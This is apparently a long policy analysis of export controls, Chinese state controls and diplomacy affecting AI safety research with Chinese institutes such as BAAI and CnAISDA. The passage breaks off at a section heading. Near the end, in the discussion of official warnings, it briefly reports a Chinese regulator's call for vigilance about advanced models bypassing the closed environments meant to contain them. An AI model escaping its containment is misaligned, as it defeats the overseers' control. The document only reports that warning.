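BAAI is on the Entity List, which limits what people may send to it. An American researcher can still meet BAAI's staff, read its papers, download its models and write a paper with its scientists. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025), US companies may deal with listed organizations, but any such transaction carries a "red flag" that calls for extra checks. Many American universities are much stricter.

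### How the license requirement works

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to goods, software and technology. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's analysis of the listing of the Chinese genomics company BGI, an item can come under the EAR because it is in the United States, is of US origin (wherever it is now), is a foreign product that contains controlled American parts, or is the direct product of certain American technology or software. "Technology" means the know-how needed to develop, produce or use an item, and people can share it by email or video call.

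Most ordinary items subject to the EAR can go to most Chinese buyers without a license. Because BAAI is listed, an exporter needs a license to send it anything subject to the EAR, even a cheap laptop, and generally can't use the license exceptions that would cover the same shipment to another buyer.

BIS reviews license applications for exports to BAAI under a "presumption of denial", which means it will refuse unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. The subsidiaries of the server company Inspur, which were added to the list in the same rule, face a stricter "policy of denial". A license to send BAAI a safety test is therefore possible in principle, but too unlikely for a project to depend on.

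BAAI's entry also carries footnote 4, which extends the license requirement to some products that foreign companies make abroad. A chip from a Taiwanese factory may contain no American parts, but the factory probably uses American design software or manufacturing equipment, and that can be enough to require a US license before the chip goes to BAAI. The provision matters mostly for chips and computers, and wouldn't normally affect a list of questions that a British scientist wrote in London.

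Civil liability under the EAR is strict, so a researcher who accidentally sends BAAI the wrong file has still broken the rules. BAAI can ask the committee that listed it to remove it. The committee then has 30 days to decide, although the bureau's checks beforehand can add to the wait. The restrictions stay in force in the meantime.

An Entity List entry also does not stop Americans from buying from a listed organization, because BIS has no authority over imports. An American laboratory could therefore receive BAAI's private tests and results without a BIS license, but would need one to send its own. BAAI would have little reason to accept such an unequal exchange for long.

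### Published work, open research and standards

The regulations exclude most published information. The exclusion, in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, covers unclassified technology and software that anyone can obtain and pass on, for example from a public website or at a conference open to the interested public. It also covers manuscripts, datasets and algorithms that a researcher intends to publish and sends to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers.

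A second exclusion protects fundamental research. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) provision *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the results of such research are not subject to the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explain that the research qualifies even if no journal ever accepts it. On this basis, BIS tells companies that they may do joint research with universities on the Entity List. The same reasoning should apply to BAAI, since the exclusion depends on the information and not on who receives it.

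The research exclusion covers a project's results but not all of its inputs. An American partner may need a license to send an existing private dataset, even though the resulting paper does not require one.

These exclusions suit AI safety research poorly. Safety researchers often have good reason to withhold part of their work, such as the prompts that got a model to explain how to grow a pathogen. But BIS does not consider research fundamental if the researchers restrict publication of the results or the methods. A team that keeps its prompts private could therefore need a license to show them to BAAI, while posting them online for everyone, which would be far more dangerous, would generally take them outside the EAR. Under the section on published material, some encryption software and files from which a machine can make a gun stay subject to the EAR even when published, but there is no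 such exception for AI models or biological tests.

The third allowance covers work on technical standards. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had worried for some years that American companies would stay out of standards meetings where Chinese companies on the Entity List were present. In September 2022, it authorized the release of specified items to listed organizations for standards work, as it recalled when it widened the allowance in July 2024. The 2024 rule put certain technology and software outside the EAR when someone releases them for a "standards-related activity". According to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department, BIS Issues New Rule To Help Safeguard U.S. Role* (2024), the standard must be published, or the participants must intend to publish it. Hogan Lovells' *BIS amends EAR to expand standards related activity exemptions* (2024) notes that the change covers releases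 to every organization on the Entity List.

American and BAAI engineers could probably use this allowance to draft a common format for AI incident reports or a published testing protocol. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024) says the rule was meant to protect US companies' participation and leadership in "legitimate" standards work. A private arrangement that two institutes merely call a standard might not qualify, so working through a recognized standards body would be safer.

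### Five exchanges between a university and BAAI

Suppose a team at an American university wants to work with BAAI on testing AI models. The table shows whether the team would probably need a US export license for each of five exchanges, and whether a British institute would need one for the same exchange if it used only its own work. A real project would need a lawyer's advice on the details.

| What passes to BAAI | From the US university | From the British institute |
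|---|---|---|
| A talk on published work at a public workshop | No | No |
| Drafts of a paper that the authors intend to publish | No | No |
| A test set that will stay private | Probably | No |
| The weights of an unreleased model | Yes | Probably not |
| Advanced AI chips | Yes | Yes, in nearly every case |

The workshop is the easiest case if it is open. A closed-door dialogue is not generally accessible to the interested public, so its participants have less legal protection, though people speak most freely there. This matters mainly when an engineer explains an unpublished method, because opinions about risk, policy or the meaning of "incident" are not technology.

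Showing a BAAI employee source code or technology that is subject to the EAR can count as a "deemed export", even on an American campus. By contrast, the Bureau of Industry and Security does not prohibit selling a laptop to a BAAI employee who is visiting the United States, but the visitor would need a license to take it home.

The university should get a written agreement at the start of the joint paper that both sides will publish, and refuse any clause that lets either partner withhold results. It should also check whether any co-author has a second job. BIS applies a listed university's restrictions to its employees but not to its students, who have no comparable duty to the institution. If BIS treats BAAI the same way, a Peking University professor who also works for BAAI would fall under BAAI's restrictions, whatever affiliation the paper lists. Even a lawful paper can cost the American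 authors money, because the National Science Foundation bans work with restricted entities.

If the team plans to release the test questions as a public benchmark, it can send them to BAAI's co-authors beforehand. A private set of questions about biological weapons has no such protection, so the university would almost certainly apply for a license and probably not get one. It could argue that the questions are not "technology", because nobody needs them to develop, produce or use any particular item. But the definition is broad, testing is a normal part of developing a model, and the university would be liable if it were wrong. Rankings of old, openly available models need no license if the team publishes them for BAAI to read.

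National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, including its export control on the weights of some advanced models. The Biden administration had created the rule in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce it.

BAAI gains nothing from this, because its entry covers every item subject to the EAR, and unpublished weights in an American laboratory almost certainly qualify. The change matters more for Chinese institutes not on a US list. Without a control specific to weights, what an American company may send them depends mainly on general controls, such as those on military end users. The legal barrier to sharing an unreleased model with an unlisted institute is therefore lower than many people would expect, but the company's interest in keeping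 its weights secret is a much stronger barrier.

BAAI can query a model over the internet without receiving its weights, which stay on the owner's computers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that supplying computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the supplier doesn't send the user goods, software or technology. By the same reasoning, ordinary query access probably isn't an export of the model, though the team could still break the rules by explaining to BAAI how the model works.

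BAAI's listing clearly restricts chips. It applies on top of the general controls on sending advanced chips to China, and also covers old or weak hardware that other Chinese buyers could receive freely. The November 2026 rule also restricts renting out computing power. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the center will provide a company headquartered in China with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is roughly the capacity of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, far more than a joint evaluation would normally use.

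### If the partner is British or Singaporean

The EAR apply to covered items wherever they are, so foreigners have to comply too. Ropes & Gray stress that non-US universities, like American ones, need authorization before they pass anything subject to the EAR to a listed organization.

A British institute that wrote its own test in Britain can give it to BAAI without a US license, though British export law still applies. If the test includes unpublished questions from an American laboratory, the institute needs a US license to pass those questions on. An institute that examines American models before their release will hold a lot of such material, some of it only in its employees' memories. Working closely with the Americans therefore makes it harder to work with BAAI, because the institute has to track where each method and result came from.

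The rules are less certain for weights that a British laboratory trained itself. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that BIS withdrew the foreign-product rule that had accompanied the control on weights. But Footnote 4 still applies to BAAI, and a cautious lawyer would check whether it could cover a model trained on American-designed chips.

The November 2026 rule also requires a license to send certain advanced chips to Singapore and several other countries where American officials see a high risk of diversion. Most customers with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. None of this would stop a Singaporean institute from red-teaming an openly released model with BAAI, as long as the institute used public methods or its own.

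### If the contact is with CnAISDA

BAAI's listing does not extend to CnAISDA. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not automatically apply an organization's restrictions to its parent, sister companies or other legally separate affiliates. Branches and operating divisions share the restrictions because they are part of the listed organization, but nobody has described CnAISDA as a branch of BAAI. BIS also treats an address shared with a listed organization as a red flag, which doesn't apply here because CnAISDA's listed address is Tsinghua's.

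Because CnAISDA is a loose network, anything technical that a foreign partner sends it will end up with one or more of its members. If the partner knows that BAAI will receive an item subject to the EAR, it needs the same license as for sending the item to BAAI directly. Using an unlisted body as a front for a listed one is also a violation. If an American institute sent a private test to the network's whole mailing list, for example, that would be an export to BAAI. The institute could safely send the test to a named Tsinghua laboratory only if Tsinghua agreed not to share it with BAAI and the institute had grounds to believe that it wouldn't.

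In September 2025, BIS issued a rule extending the restrictions to foreign organizations at least half owned by listed ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the rule for one year that November, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports that BIS has since extended the suspension by two months. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) explains that the suspension is part of a trade truce under which Beijing has suspended its own export restrictions on rare earth minerals. A Chinese AI company's legal position may therefore depend on that truce.

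The rule would probably not apply to CnAISDA even if it came into force. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that the rule tests ownership, not control, and adds together the stakes of listed owners. Nobody is known to own shares in CnAISDA. If its eight founders owned it equally, BAAI would have 12.5 percent, and three more founders would have to be added to a covered list before listed owners held half.

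The rule would matter more for any company that BAAI set up and still owns at least half of, because that company would face the same license requirements as BAAI, including those under footnote 4. In Crowell & Moring's view, exporters already have some duty to check ownership, because a related warning sign still applies while the rule is suspended. An exporter who knows that a listed organization owns part of a foreign company, but not how much, is expected to find out or apply for a license.

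### The SDN list and the Pentagon's lists

An SDN listing would change nearly every answer in the table because it also prohibits services. *Institutional Eligibility*, the policy of the leading AI conference NeurIPS, counts peer review, editing and publishing as services. An American could review a paper from BAAI but not one from an SDN. Even a public workshop would be risky if the organizers had to put a listed speaker on the program.

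The Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies mainly restricts what the Pentagon itself buys. It does not by itself forbid American scientists to work with a listed company. The Pentagon added 65 names on 8 June 2026, including Alibaba and Baidu, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Dueling lists* (2026). Westerners therefore do not avoid US lists simply by working with Chinese companies instead of state-backed institutes.

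The Section 1286 list affects research funding. A professor who works with a listed institution commits no export offense but may lose a Pentagon grant. The fiscal year 2023 version, reproduced in the University of Southern California's *Restricted Parties*, included none of CnAISDA's eight founders. It did include the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Shenyang Institute of Automation, which is easy to confuse with the academy's Institute of Automation in Beijing, the CnAISDA member. A name search that returns the wrong institute could end a lawful project, so it helps to check the address too.

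### Universities that go further than the law

In its guidance, USC tells researchers that they can "usually not" collaborate with someone from a restricted entity without a federal license, which the government often denies. It calls such work extremely high risk if the partner is in China, and says that sharing materials or data is prohibited. BIS, by contrast, allows joint research with listed universities if it stays within the fundamental research exclusion, and the published-information rule covers datasets that researchers intend to release.

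The guidance goes further than the regulations in smaller ways too. USC tells staff they cannot pay restricted parties or accept funds from them without a license, whereas the Bureau of Industry and Security says the EAR do not in themselves prohibit a bank transfer involving a listed organization. USC also asks staff to consult its compliance office before commenting on a paper from a restricted entity, and says that presenting work they have already published "may be allowed in limited cases". This is partly because the guidance gives the same answers for several lists, so the advice for a professor who wants to contact BAAI also has to be safe for someone dealing with an SDN.

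Other universities are less categorical. George Mason University's *Additional Restrictions Placed on Universities in China* warns its researchers about several listed Chinese institutions, including the University of Science and Technology of China. It describes the license requirement accurately, then says that the risk of an accidental violation is significantly high and asks anyone considering contact with these institutions to speak to the university first. A researcher at George Mason could still get permission for an open paper.

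Universities have sensible reasons to be cautious. Liability is strict, federal agencies weigh a researcher's foreign ties when they award grants, and the university would bear the consequences of a mistake while gaining little from one professor's paper on AI safety. A compliance officer can check a name against a list in seconds but can't read every email a research team sends, so refusing the whole project is the easiest way to be sure of avoiding a violation.

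A strict policy is badly matched to the risk because it stops formal projects with written plans, which a university could have supervised, but may not stop private conversations. Ropes & Gray note that a university's screening may miss informal collaborations and discussion groups, because they involve no contract to check.

The Wire China found similar caution among American scientists. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, said people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at a large public university said that "everyone tends to overreact" to be on the safe side. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analyzed 1.4 million publications, found that joint US-Chinese work on AI peaked in 2019, well before BAAI's listing. Visa restrictions and past prosecutions of scientists of Chinese heritage also discouraged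 such work. The Wire China expected BAAI's listing to make international work on AI's risks harder. That effect is hard to measure because there is no record of projects that researchers were too afraid to propose.

### NeurIPS and the IEEE

The clearest recent case of an organization misreading the lists is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), an annual international AI research conference run by a California foundation. On 23 March 2026, the organizers published a handbook that said they would not accept papers from institutions under US sanctions. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) reports that the handbook linked to a Treasury search tool that covers more restrictions than the conference has to follow.

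The tool covered companies such as Huawei, SenseTime and Megvii. It searches the Treasury's lists, not the Commerce Department's Entity List, so BAAI may not have been affected, but few researchers would have known that. More papers at the previous year's conference had come from China than from the United States, and Tsinghua had overtaken Google as the largest contributor.

The China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation for technology professionals, announced on 27 March that it would stop funding members to attend NeurIPS. NeurIPS reversed the policy the same day, Baptista reported for Reuters. NeurIPS apologized, blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and limited the ban to the SDN list. The corrected policy still wrongly describes the Treasury office that keeps the list as part of the State Department.

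The boycott continued after the reversal. The Chinese association still refused to count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 when assessing scientists' work. A Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared that doing so would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. These scientists were acting much like the American professors who avoid lawful contact. The association also approached the organizers of Chinese AI conferences about how to compete with foreign conferences.

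A similar episode in 2019 is closer to BAAI's situation because it involved the Entity List. After the Commerce Department added Huawei to the list that May, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US-based professional body, barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. Chinese academics protested, and the IEEE lifted the restriction within days, after the department clarified that the rules didn't require it. The EAR expressly exclude manuscripts submitted for publication.

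The IEEE had already been through a dispute over Treasury sanctions. In 2004, the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission before editing papers from embargoed countries, so the IEEE could keep reviewing and editing work from Iran and Cuba, among others. Even with that experience, the IEEE misjudged the Entity List fifteen years later, so a small AI safety group without a lawyer is quite likely to do the same. BIS gives advisory opinions on request, and in both the 2019 and 2026 cases the organizers could have avoided the damage by asking the government first.

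### Other countries' lists

America's allies restrict research with China in different ways. Canada comes closest to a research blacklist. Since 2024, it has denied federal grants for work in sensitive fields, including AI, if any of the researchers has ties to a foreign institution on a published list. Japan publishes a list of foreign organizations that exporters should treat with caution because of concerns about weapons programs. Britain relies more on vetting foreign students and researchers in sensitive subjects than on naming institutions. A project involving several countries has to meet each country's rules, so a Canadian researcher may lose a grant over a partner that Britain accepts.

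China now has its own lists, and Squire Patton Boggs describes four main ones. The sanctions list is the most severe because it bars anyone in China from dealing or cooperating with those on it. The unreliable entity list commonly blocks trade with China and new investment there. A third list cuts foreign organizations off from Chinese dual-use goods. It covers fewer goods than its American counterpart because China has no equivalent of the American category that brings nearly every commercial item under export control. The fourth, a watch list, makes export licenses harder to get.

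On 22 June 2026, two weeks after the Pentagon expanded the 1260H list, Beijing barred 46 American companies, mostly defense contractors, from selling to Chinese government bodies. It also cut off ten, including drone makers and two rare earth companies, from Chinese dual-use goods. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs interprets the measures as restrained retaliation, though Beijing did not call them that.

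China's lists could eventually affect safety work directly. Several leading American AI companies have Pentagon contracts, and ties of this kind have put other American companies on those lists. If Beijing added one of these AI companies to its sanctions list, Shanghai AI Laboratory or Tsinghua could no longer cooperate with it on anything, including a public paper. That ban would be broader than the one Washington has imposed on dealings with BAAI.

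## Party and state control over what the institutes can say and do

Beijing can limit an institute's foreign contacts without putting anyone on a list. Officials influence who runs the institutes, can call on their staff under intelligence law, and decide whether some researchers may go abroad. These ties make the institutes less independent, but foreigners might want to talk to them for the same reason, because the state is more likely to listen to people close to it.

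### Party committees, posts and money

China's Higher Education Law puts the president of a public university under the leadership of its Party committee. The Party's constitution requires a Party organization wherever three or more full members work, including in research institutes and social organizations. A private non-profit such as BAAI can therefore have one too, though it would usually have less formal power there than in a public university.

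Singer and colleagues note that university presidents are generally Party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national goals. Presidents are unlikely to read every paper on AI risk before publication, so control probably works more through self-censorship. Researchers depend on the state for posts and grants and have good reason to avoid embarrassing it. There is almost no public evidence of how Party committees at CnAISDA's members treat safety research.

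The institutes also answer to different parts of the state. The industry ministry can direct the work of CAICT and CCID. The Beijing city government backs BAAI, and a city that wants to attract AI companies may be more willing than a ministry to welcome foreign scientists at a conference. So one institute may be free to discuss something that another avoids, even though the Party is present in both.

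### The National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of China's 2017 intelligence law applies to everyone at the institutes. It obliges every organization and citizen to help the state's intelligence agencies "in accordance with the law" and to keep secret what they know about the agencies' work (*PRC National Intelligence Law*, 2017, English translation).

People disagree about how much this provision requires. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) gives perhaps the broadest reading, that the Party announced it would compel citizens and companies to steal secrets from the rest of the world. The provision does not mention stealing. On a narrower reading, "in accordance with the law" means that people must help when an agency makes a lawful request but have no duty to look for secrets. The law's next article also tells intelligence agencies to respect human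 rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organizations.

The American legal site Lawfare points out that earlier laws had already given officials many of the same powers, such as entering restricted premises and questioning staff. But it describes the older Counterespionage Law as far more defensive, meaning that it mainly obliges people to protect China's own security. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, a paper from Canada's intelligence service, adds that the Chinese agencies exist to support Party rule as well as the state's economic and social interests. An agency might therefore ask a scientist about matters unrelated to weapons, such as what a foreign delegation thinks about export controls or how a company detects users trying to get around its safeguards.

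The narrower reading seems closer to the text, but it offers a foreign partner little protection, because a Chinese scientist cannot contest a request in an independent court. The secrecy duty matters just as much, because a scientist could sincerely promise to keep a British test private, receive a request for it from an intelligence agency, and be legally unable to tell the British. How often agencies make such requests is unknown. Anyone who sends sensitive material to China should therefore assume that the state can get it, even if the recipient is honest.

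### Secrecy about Chinese models

Other rules limit what Chinese researchers can reveal. China widened its legal definition of espionage in 2023, according to a bulletin from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023). The definition previously covered state secrets and intelligence, and now also covers any documents, data, materials or items related to national security interests, a phrase the law does not define.

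The bulletin warned American companies, but the vagueness could also affect safety researchers. Suppose a tester at Shanghai AI Laboratory finds that an unreleased Chinese model can break into power station networks. The finding plainly bears on national security, so the tester would take a risk by mentioning it to a foreign colleague without approval. Discussing a published paper is much less risky. The rules therefore most discourage discussion of unreleased systems, which foreign governments know least about.

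### Who may travel

Beijing has for years restricted foreign travel by prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state companies. In 2026 it extended the restrictions to private AI companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that officials choose people for their importance to the country as well as their seniority or employer. Those chosen need approval before leaving the country. A year earlier, Chinese authorities had advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States, the Wall Street Journal reported.

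By September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval for even short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). The curbs are not a ban, and neither report mentions officials refusing permission to anyone who wanted to attend a safety meeting.

A separate regulation came into force on 15 September. *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, lists the regulation's aims as orderly administration, the protection of travelers' rights, and national security. Article 4, in a translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism, lets the commerce ministry and other departments stop citizens from leaving the country if those citizens have broken export control or technology trade rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security.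 Citizens who break the law abroad in ways that harm national security can be barred from leaving again for six months to three years after they return.

Song and Guan, writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that the technology provision requires an actual violation, so officials may not use it against someone just because of that person's job or employer. This is reassuring about the regulation but not about the approval system Bloomberg described, which selects people for the importance of their work whether or not they have broken any rule. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, thought the regulation gave the authorities a "wide remit" and said outsiders would learn how they use it only from actual cases, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

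These controls probably affect who attends a meeting more than whether it happens. The engineers who train the strongest models are the most likely to need permission to travel, while a professor of public policy may travel freely. A foreign organizer who wants to hear about failed experiments could therefore get a delegation with no experience of running experiments. Meeting in China, as CnAISDA's July 2026 dialogue in Shanghai did, avoids this problem, but foreign participants then have to consider the risk of being detained. Chong mentioned Min Zin, an American political analyst whom China detained in Yunnan province in June 2026. The US government called the detention improper, and Beijing said he was suspected of breaking Chinese law.

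### Independence and influence

An institute close to the Party is less free to disagree with it than an independent scientist is, but may be better able to get a message to the people who decide. Choosing between the two is a real dilemma, but it depends on closeness bringing influence, and CnAISDA is a reason to doubt that it does.

Fu Ying wrote that the network was "established with government support". Singer and colleagues found the claim credible, but they could not determine what the support was or which department gave it. They thought the department might be the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main economic planning agency, which had recently become more involved in AI. The industry ministry, the science ministry and the Cyberspace Administration had done more than the commission to shape China's AI rules.

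It matters which department backs CnAISDA. If it is the economic planners, a foreign warning about a dangerous model might go to officials whose main concern is growth, not to the regulator that can keep the model off the market. The ambiguity about its backing is also convenient for Beijing, because CnAISDA's experts can represent China abroad while the government can still treat what they say as private opinion.

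CnAISDA's launch document called for thresholds that would give early warning when an AI system could cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's survival, and for countries to be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. These were bold proposals for a government-backed body, but no ministry signed them. At launch, the network's website was only in English, so few Chinese officials or companies were likely to find the network that way. The launch did show that Beijing would discuss advanced AI outside the United Nations, its usual preferred venue.

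The network's individual members have clearer routes to officials than the network itself. Xue Lan chaired an advisory body to the science ministry that in 2021 published ethical norms for AI, including a call to keep AI under human control at all times. Zeng Yi belongs to the national committee on AI governance. Both men worked on these questions before CnAISDA existed, so a foreigner trying to get a message to Beijing would probably learn more from a scientist's committee seats than from membership of the network.

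The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is much closer to the state, as a think tank under the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. In September 2026, it proposed a shared vocabulary for AI risks that would not involve sharing model weights.

CICIR is a think tank under the ministry and has little independence. Anything foreign participants tell its researchers may reach the ministry, and they are unlikely to get unguarded answers about the weaknesses of Chinese models. For some purposes, the connection to the ministry is an advantage. If an American expert wants China's security officials to understand how an AI agent might cause an accident that looks like an attack, CICIR is a fairly direct route. Its proposals may also indicate what those officials could accept, although it can propose ideas that the ministry has not approved.

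The vocabulary proposal requires little trust in CICIR. Foreign specialists can judge whether a definition of "loss of control" is clear regardless of who wrote it, and agreeing on one gives the ministry nothing it could use against them. If CICIR proposed exchanging incident reports, that would require more trust, because the reports could reveal security flaws to an intelligence agency that might exploit them. Foreign partners would be sensible to share with an institute this close to the state only what they are content for the ministry to have.

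### What Andrew Yao's warnings show

Members of the institutes sometimes do more than repeat official policy, so foreigners may learn things from them that they could not learn from government documents. In July 2024, Andrew Yao told the government-backed World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves. "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said.

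Party policy did not require anything like this. Later that month, the Party's leadership adopted the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". Singer and colleagues describe this as the Party's most authoritative endorsement of AI safety up to then. The decision did not specify which risks the system should address, though the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. China's 2023 rules on generative AI had concentrated on preventing politically sensitive output. Zeng Yi and other Chinese scientists had also signed the statement on extinction risk in May 2023, six months before their government endorsed the declaration at Britain's Bletchley Park summit, which mentioned catastrophic harm.

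Members of CnAISDA's institutes have gone beyond official policy in public and kept their positions. This is good evidence that they mean what they say about extinction, but weaker evidence that they could speak frankly about other subjects, because they can warn that AI might destroy humanity without blaming any ministry or Chinese company. Yao also has unusual standing, since Xi Jinping has praised his scientific work in a public letter. A younger researcher might not risk saying the same things.

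Such warnings have also become less informative as Chinese officials have begun to voice similar concerns, so a Chinese scientist who raises these dangers today is agreeing with the regulator. In March 2025, China's ambassador in Washington compared AI development to opening Pandora's box. The 2026 version of the AI Safety Governance Framework mentions AI systems that improve themselves. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the cyberspace regulator called on 1 September 2026 for vigilance about advanced models bypassing the closed environments meant to contain them.

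Saying things that are inconvenient for China is a harder test of the institutes' candor. In her article on CnAISDA's launch, Fu openly disagreed with Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that releasing ever more powerful models could lead to catastrophe. She accepted that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency helps people find problems. The argument is respectable, and many Western researchers share it. But it also suits China's leading AI companies, which give away many of their best models, so making it doesn't show much independence.

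The test results that Shanghai AI Laboratory published with Concordia AI in 2025 are better evidence because they covered Chinese systems by name. A report that a prominent Chinese model had failed a dangerous-capability test before release, or that a ministry had ignored a warning, would be stronger still. Chinese institutes may well discuss such things privately with officials. A foreign partner can rely on the institutes for honest general views about risk, but should test particular Chinese models to check what the institutes say about them.

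### China's draft export rules

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of technologies banned or restricted from export. The plan would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require a license to export the other 17. It was still a draft in mid-November, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

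The license requirement would cover the core technology of a large model that meets at least one of several thresholds. Core technology includes the model's weights, source code and important checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. A model would meet a threshold if it took at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train or has at least two trillion parameters. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max are that large. A smaller model could also qualify by ranking among the world's top ten on measures that include performance, usage and safety, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

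The two ministries would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive category of national data, and of AI tools that write and alter malicious code. Tools that help find software vulnerabilities would need a license if they are advanced enough. The commerce ministry says it wants to keep such technologies from non-state actors and malicious entities and to ensure that AI stays under human control. Western governments give similar reasons for their own controls. KSL notes that in June the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from two of its strongest models, a restriction it later lifted.

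The draft has generous exceptions for research. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that it does not cover technology already in the public domain through open release or academic papers. Exports for new open releases, joint research that uses foreign resources, and international standards work would qualify for automatic licenses. In its published answers to reporters, the commerce ministry says such exports could in most cases go ahead as soon as the exporter reports them. It also says letting foreigners use a restricted model through a website or programming interface does not count as exporting it.

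For a Chinese institute that wants to exchange evaluations, the draft would probably work as follows.

| What the Chinese institute provides | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| A published paper or public test set | Outside the rules |
| Online use of a restricted model | Not an export of the model |
| Weights of an unreleased model above a threshold | License, automatic for some joint research |
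| Private tools for finding software flaws, if advanced enough | License |
| Tools that write and alter malicious code | Banned |

Unlike the American restrictions on BAAI, which depend on who receives an item, the Chinese draft restricts exports mainly by the type of item. A Chinese institute would need the same kind of license to send a covered tool to a friendly university in Singapore as to a laboratory in California. The main exception favors members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China promotes. The ministry promises them extra help with exports for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making, which could give governments a reason to join.

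The draft would disrupt tests of cyber abilities most. An American laboratory can receive BAAI's private hacking tests without a US license, but under the draft BAAI might need a Chinese license to send them, or might not be allowed to send them at all. The draft would also ban exports of some pathogen technology, which could affect a biological test whose questions draw on unpublished laboratory methods, depending on how officials define that technology. It would not affect comparisons of old open models.

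One part of the plan took effect on 16 October. Anyone who transfers a listed technology abroad or licenses it for use there must now first register with the commerce ministry. Exporters have to name the recipient and the country and describe the technology and its intended use, according to the Hong Kong news service 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). A joint project that hands over a large model's unpublished weights would therefore give Beijing a record of which foreign institute received them and why.

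Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licensing, according to a state broadcaster's account in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, so registration does not seem to be a disguised ban. But the government had an interest in publicizing early successes, and these were two large companies with ordinary business abroad. An institute that wants to send a foreign government worrying test results and the model that produced them may wait longer for an answer.

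Online access is the easiest way around the Chinese and US rules. The Chinese draft does not treat it as an export of the model, and US rules probably don't treat ordinary access to an American model as one either. A British and a Chinese institute could therefore each run private tests on the other country's closed models without exchanging weights or questions. The developers would have to agree, and each developer could see the questions as they arrived unless the testers used a protected computing environment.

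## Whom Western governments have agreed to deal with

Western governments have generally been willing to meet Chinese officials and sign broad statements about AI risk, while keeping China out of their arrangements for testing models. In 2026, the United States opened an official AI dialogue with Beijing, but trade officials lead it, and neither government has given its safety institutes a public role.

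### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited China to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, over objections from his own party. His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation. Sunak argued that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. China sent a vice minister of science and technology, and the guest list also included the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent. China signed the summit's declaration alongside the European Union and 27 other countries.

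On the second day, a smaller group of governments met leading AI companies and agreed on plans for testing advanced models before release. China was not part of that group. It also did not sign the statement on safety science that ten countries and the EU agreed to in Seoul the following May. That statement led to the international network of AI safety institutes.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were the EU and nine countries, including Britain, Canada, Singapore and the United States. In a trial, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model, which anyone could download, and found that small differences in method changed the results. A Chinese institute could have run the same tests without receiving anything secret. But China had no agreed counterpart to send, because several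 groups were still competing for the role.

CnAISDA's launch in Paris in February 2025 filled that gap. France was hosting the summit, so at least one Western government was willing to give the network a platform. On the same day, US Vice President JD Vance warned governments there against technology partnerships with authoritarian regimes. Six weeks later, the United States added BAAI to the Entity List. The stated reasons concerned defense work, so the listing doesn't appear to have been aimed at CnAISDA, but it gave governments a new reason to hesitate soon after the launch had removed the old one.

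### What the institutes' counterparts have done

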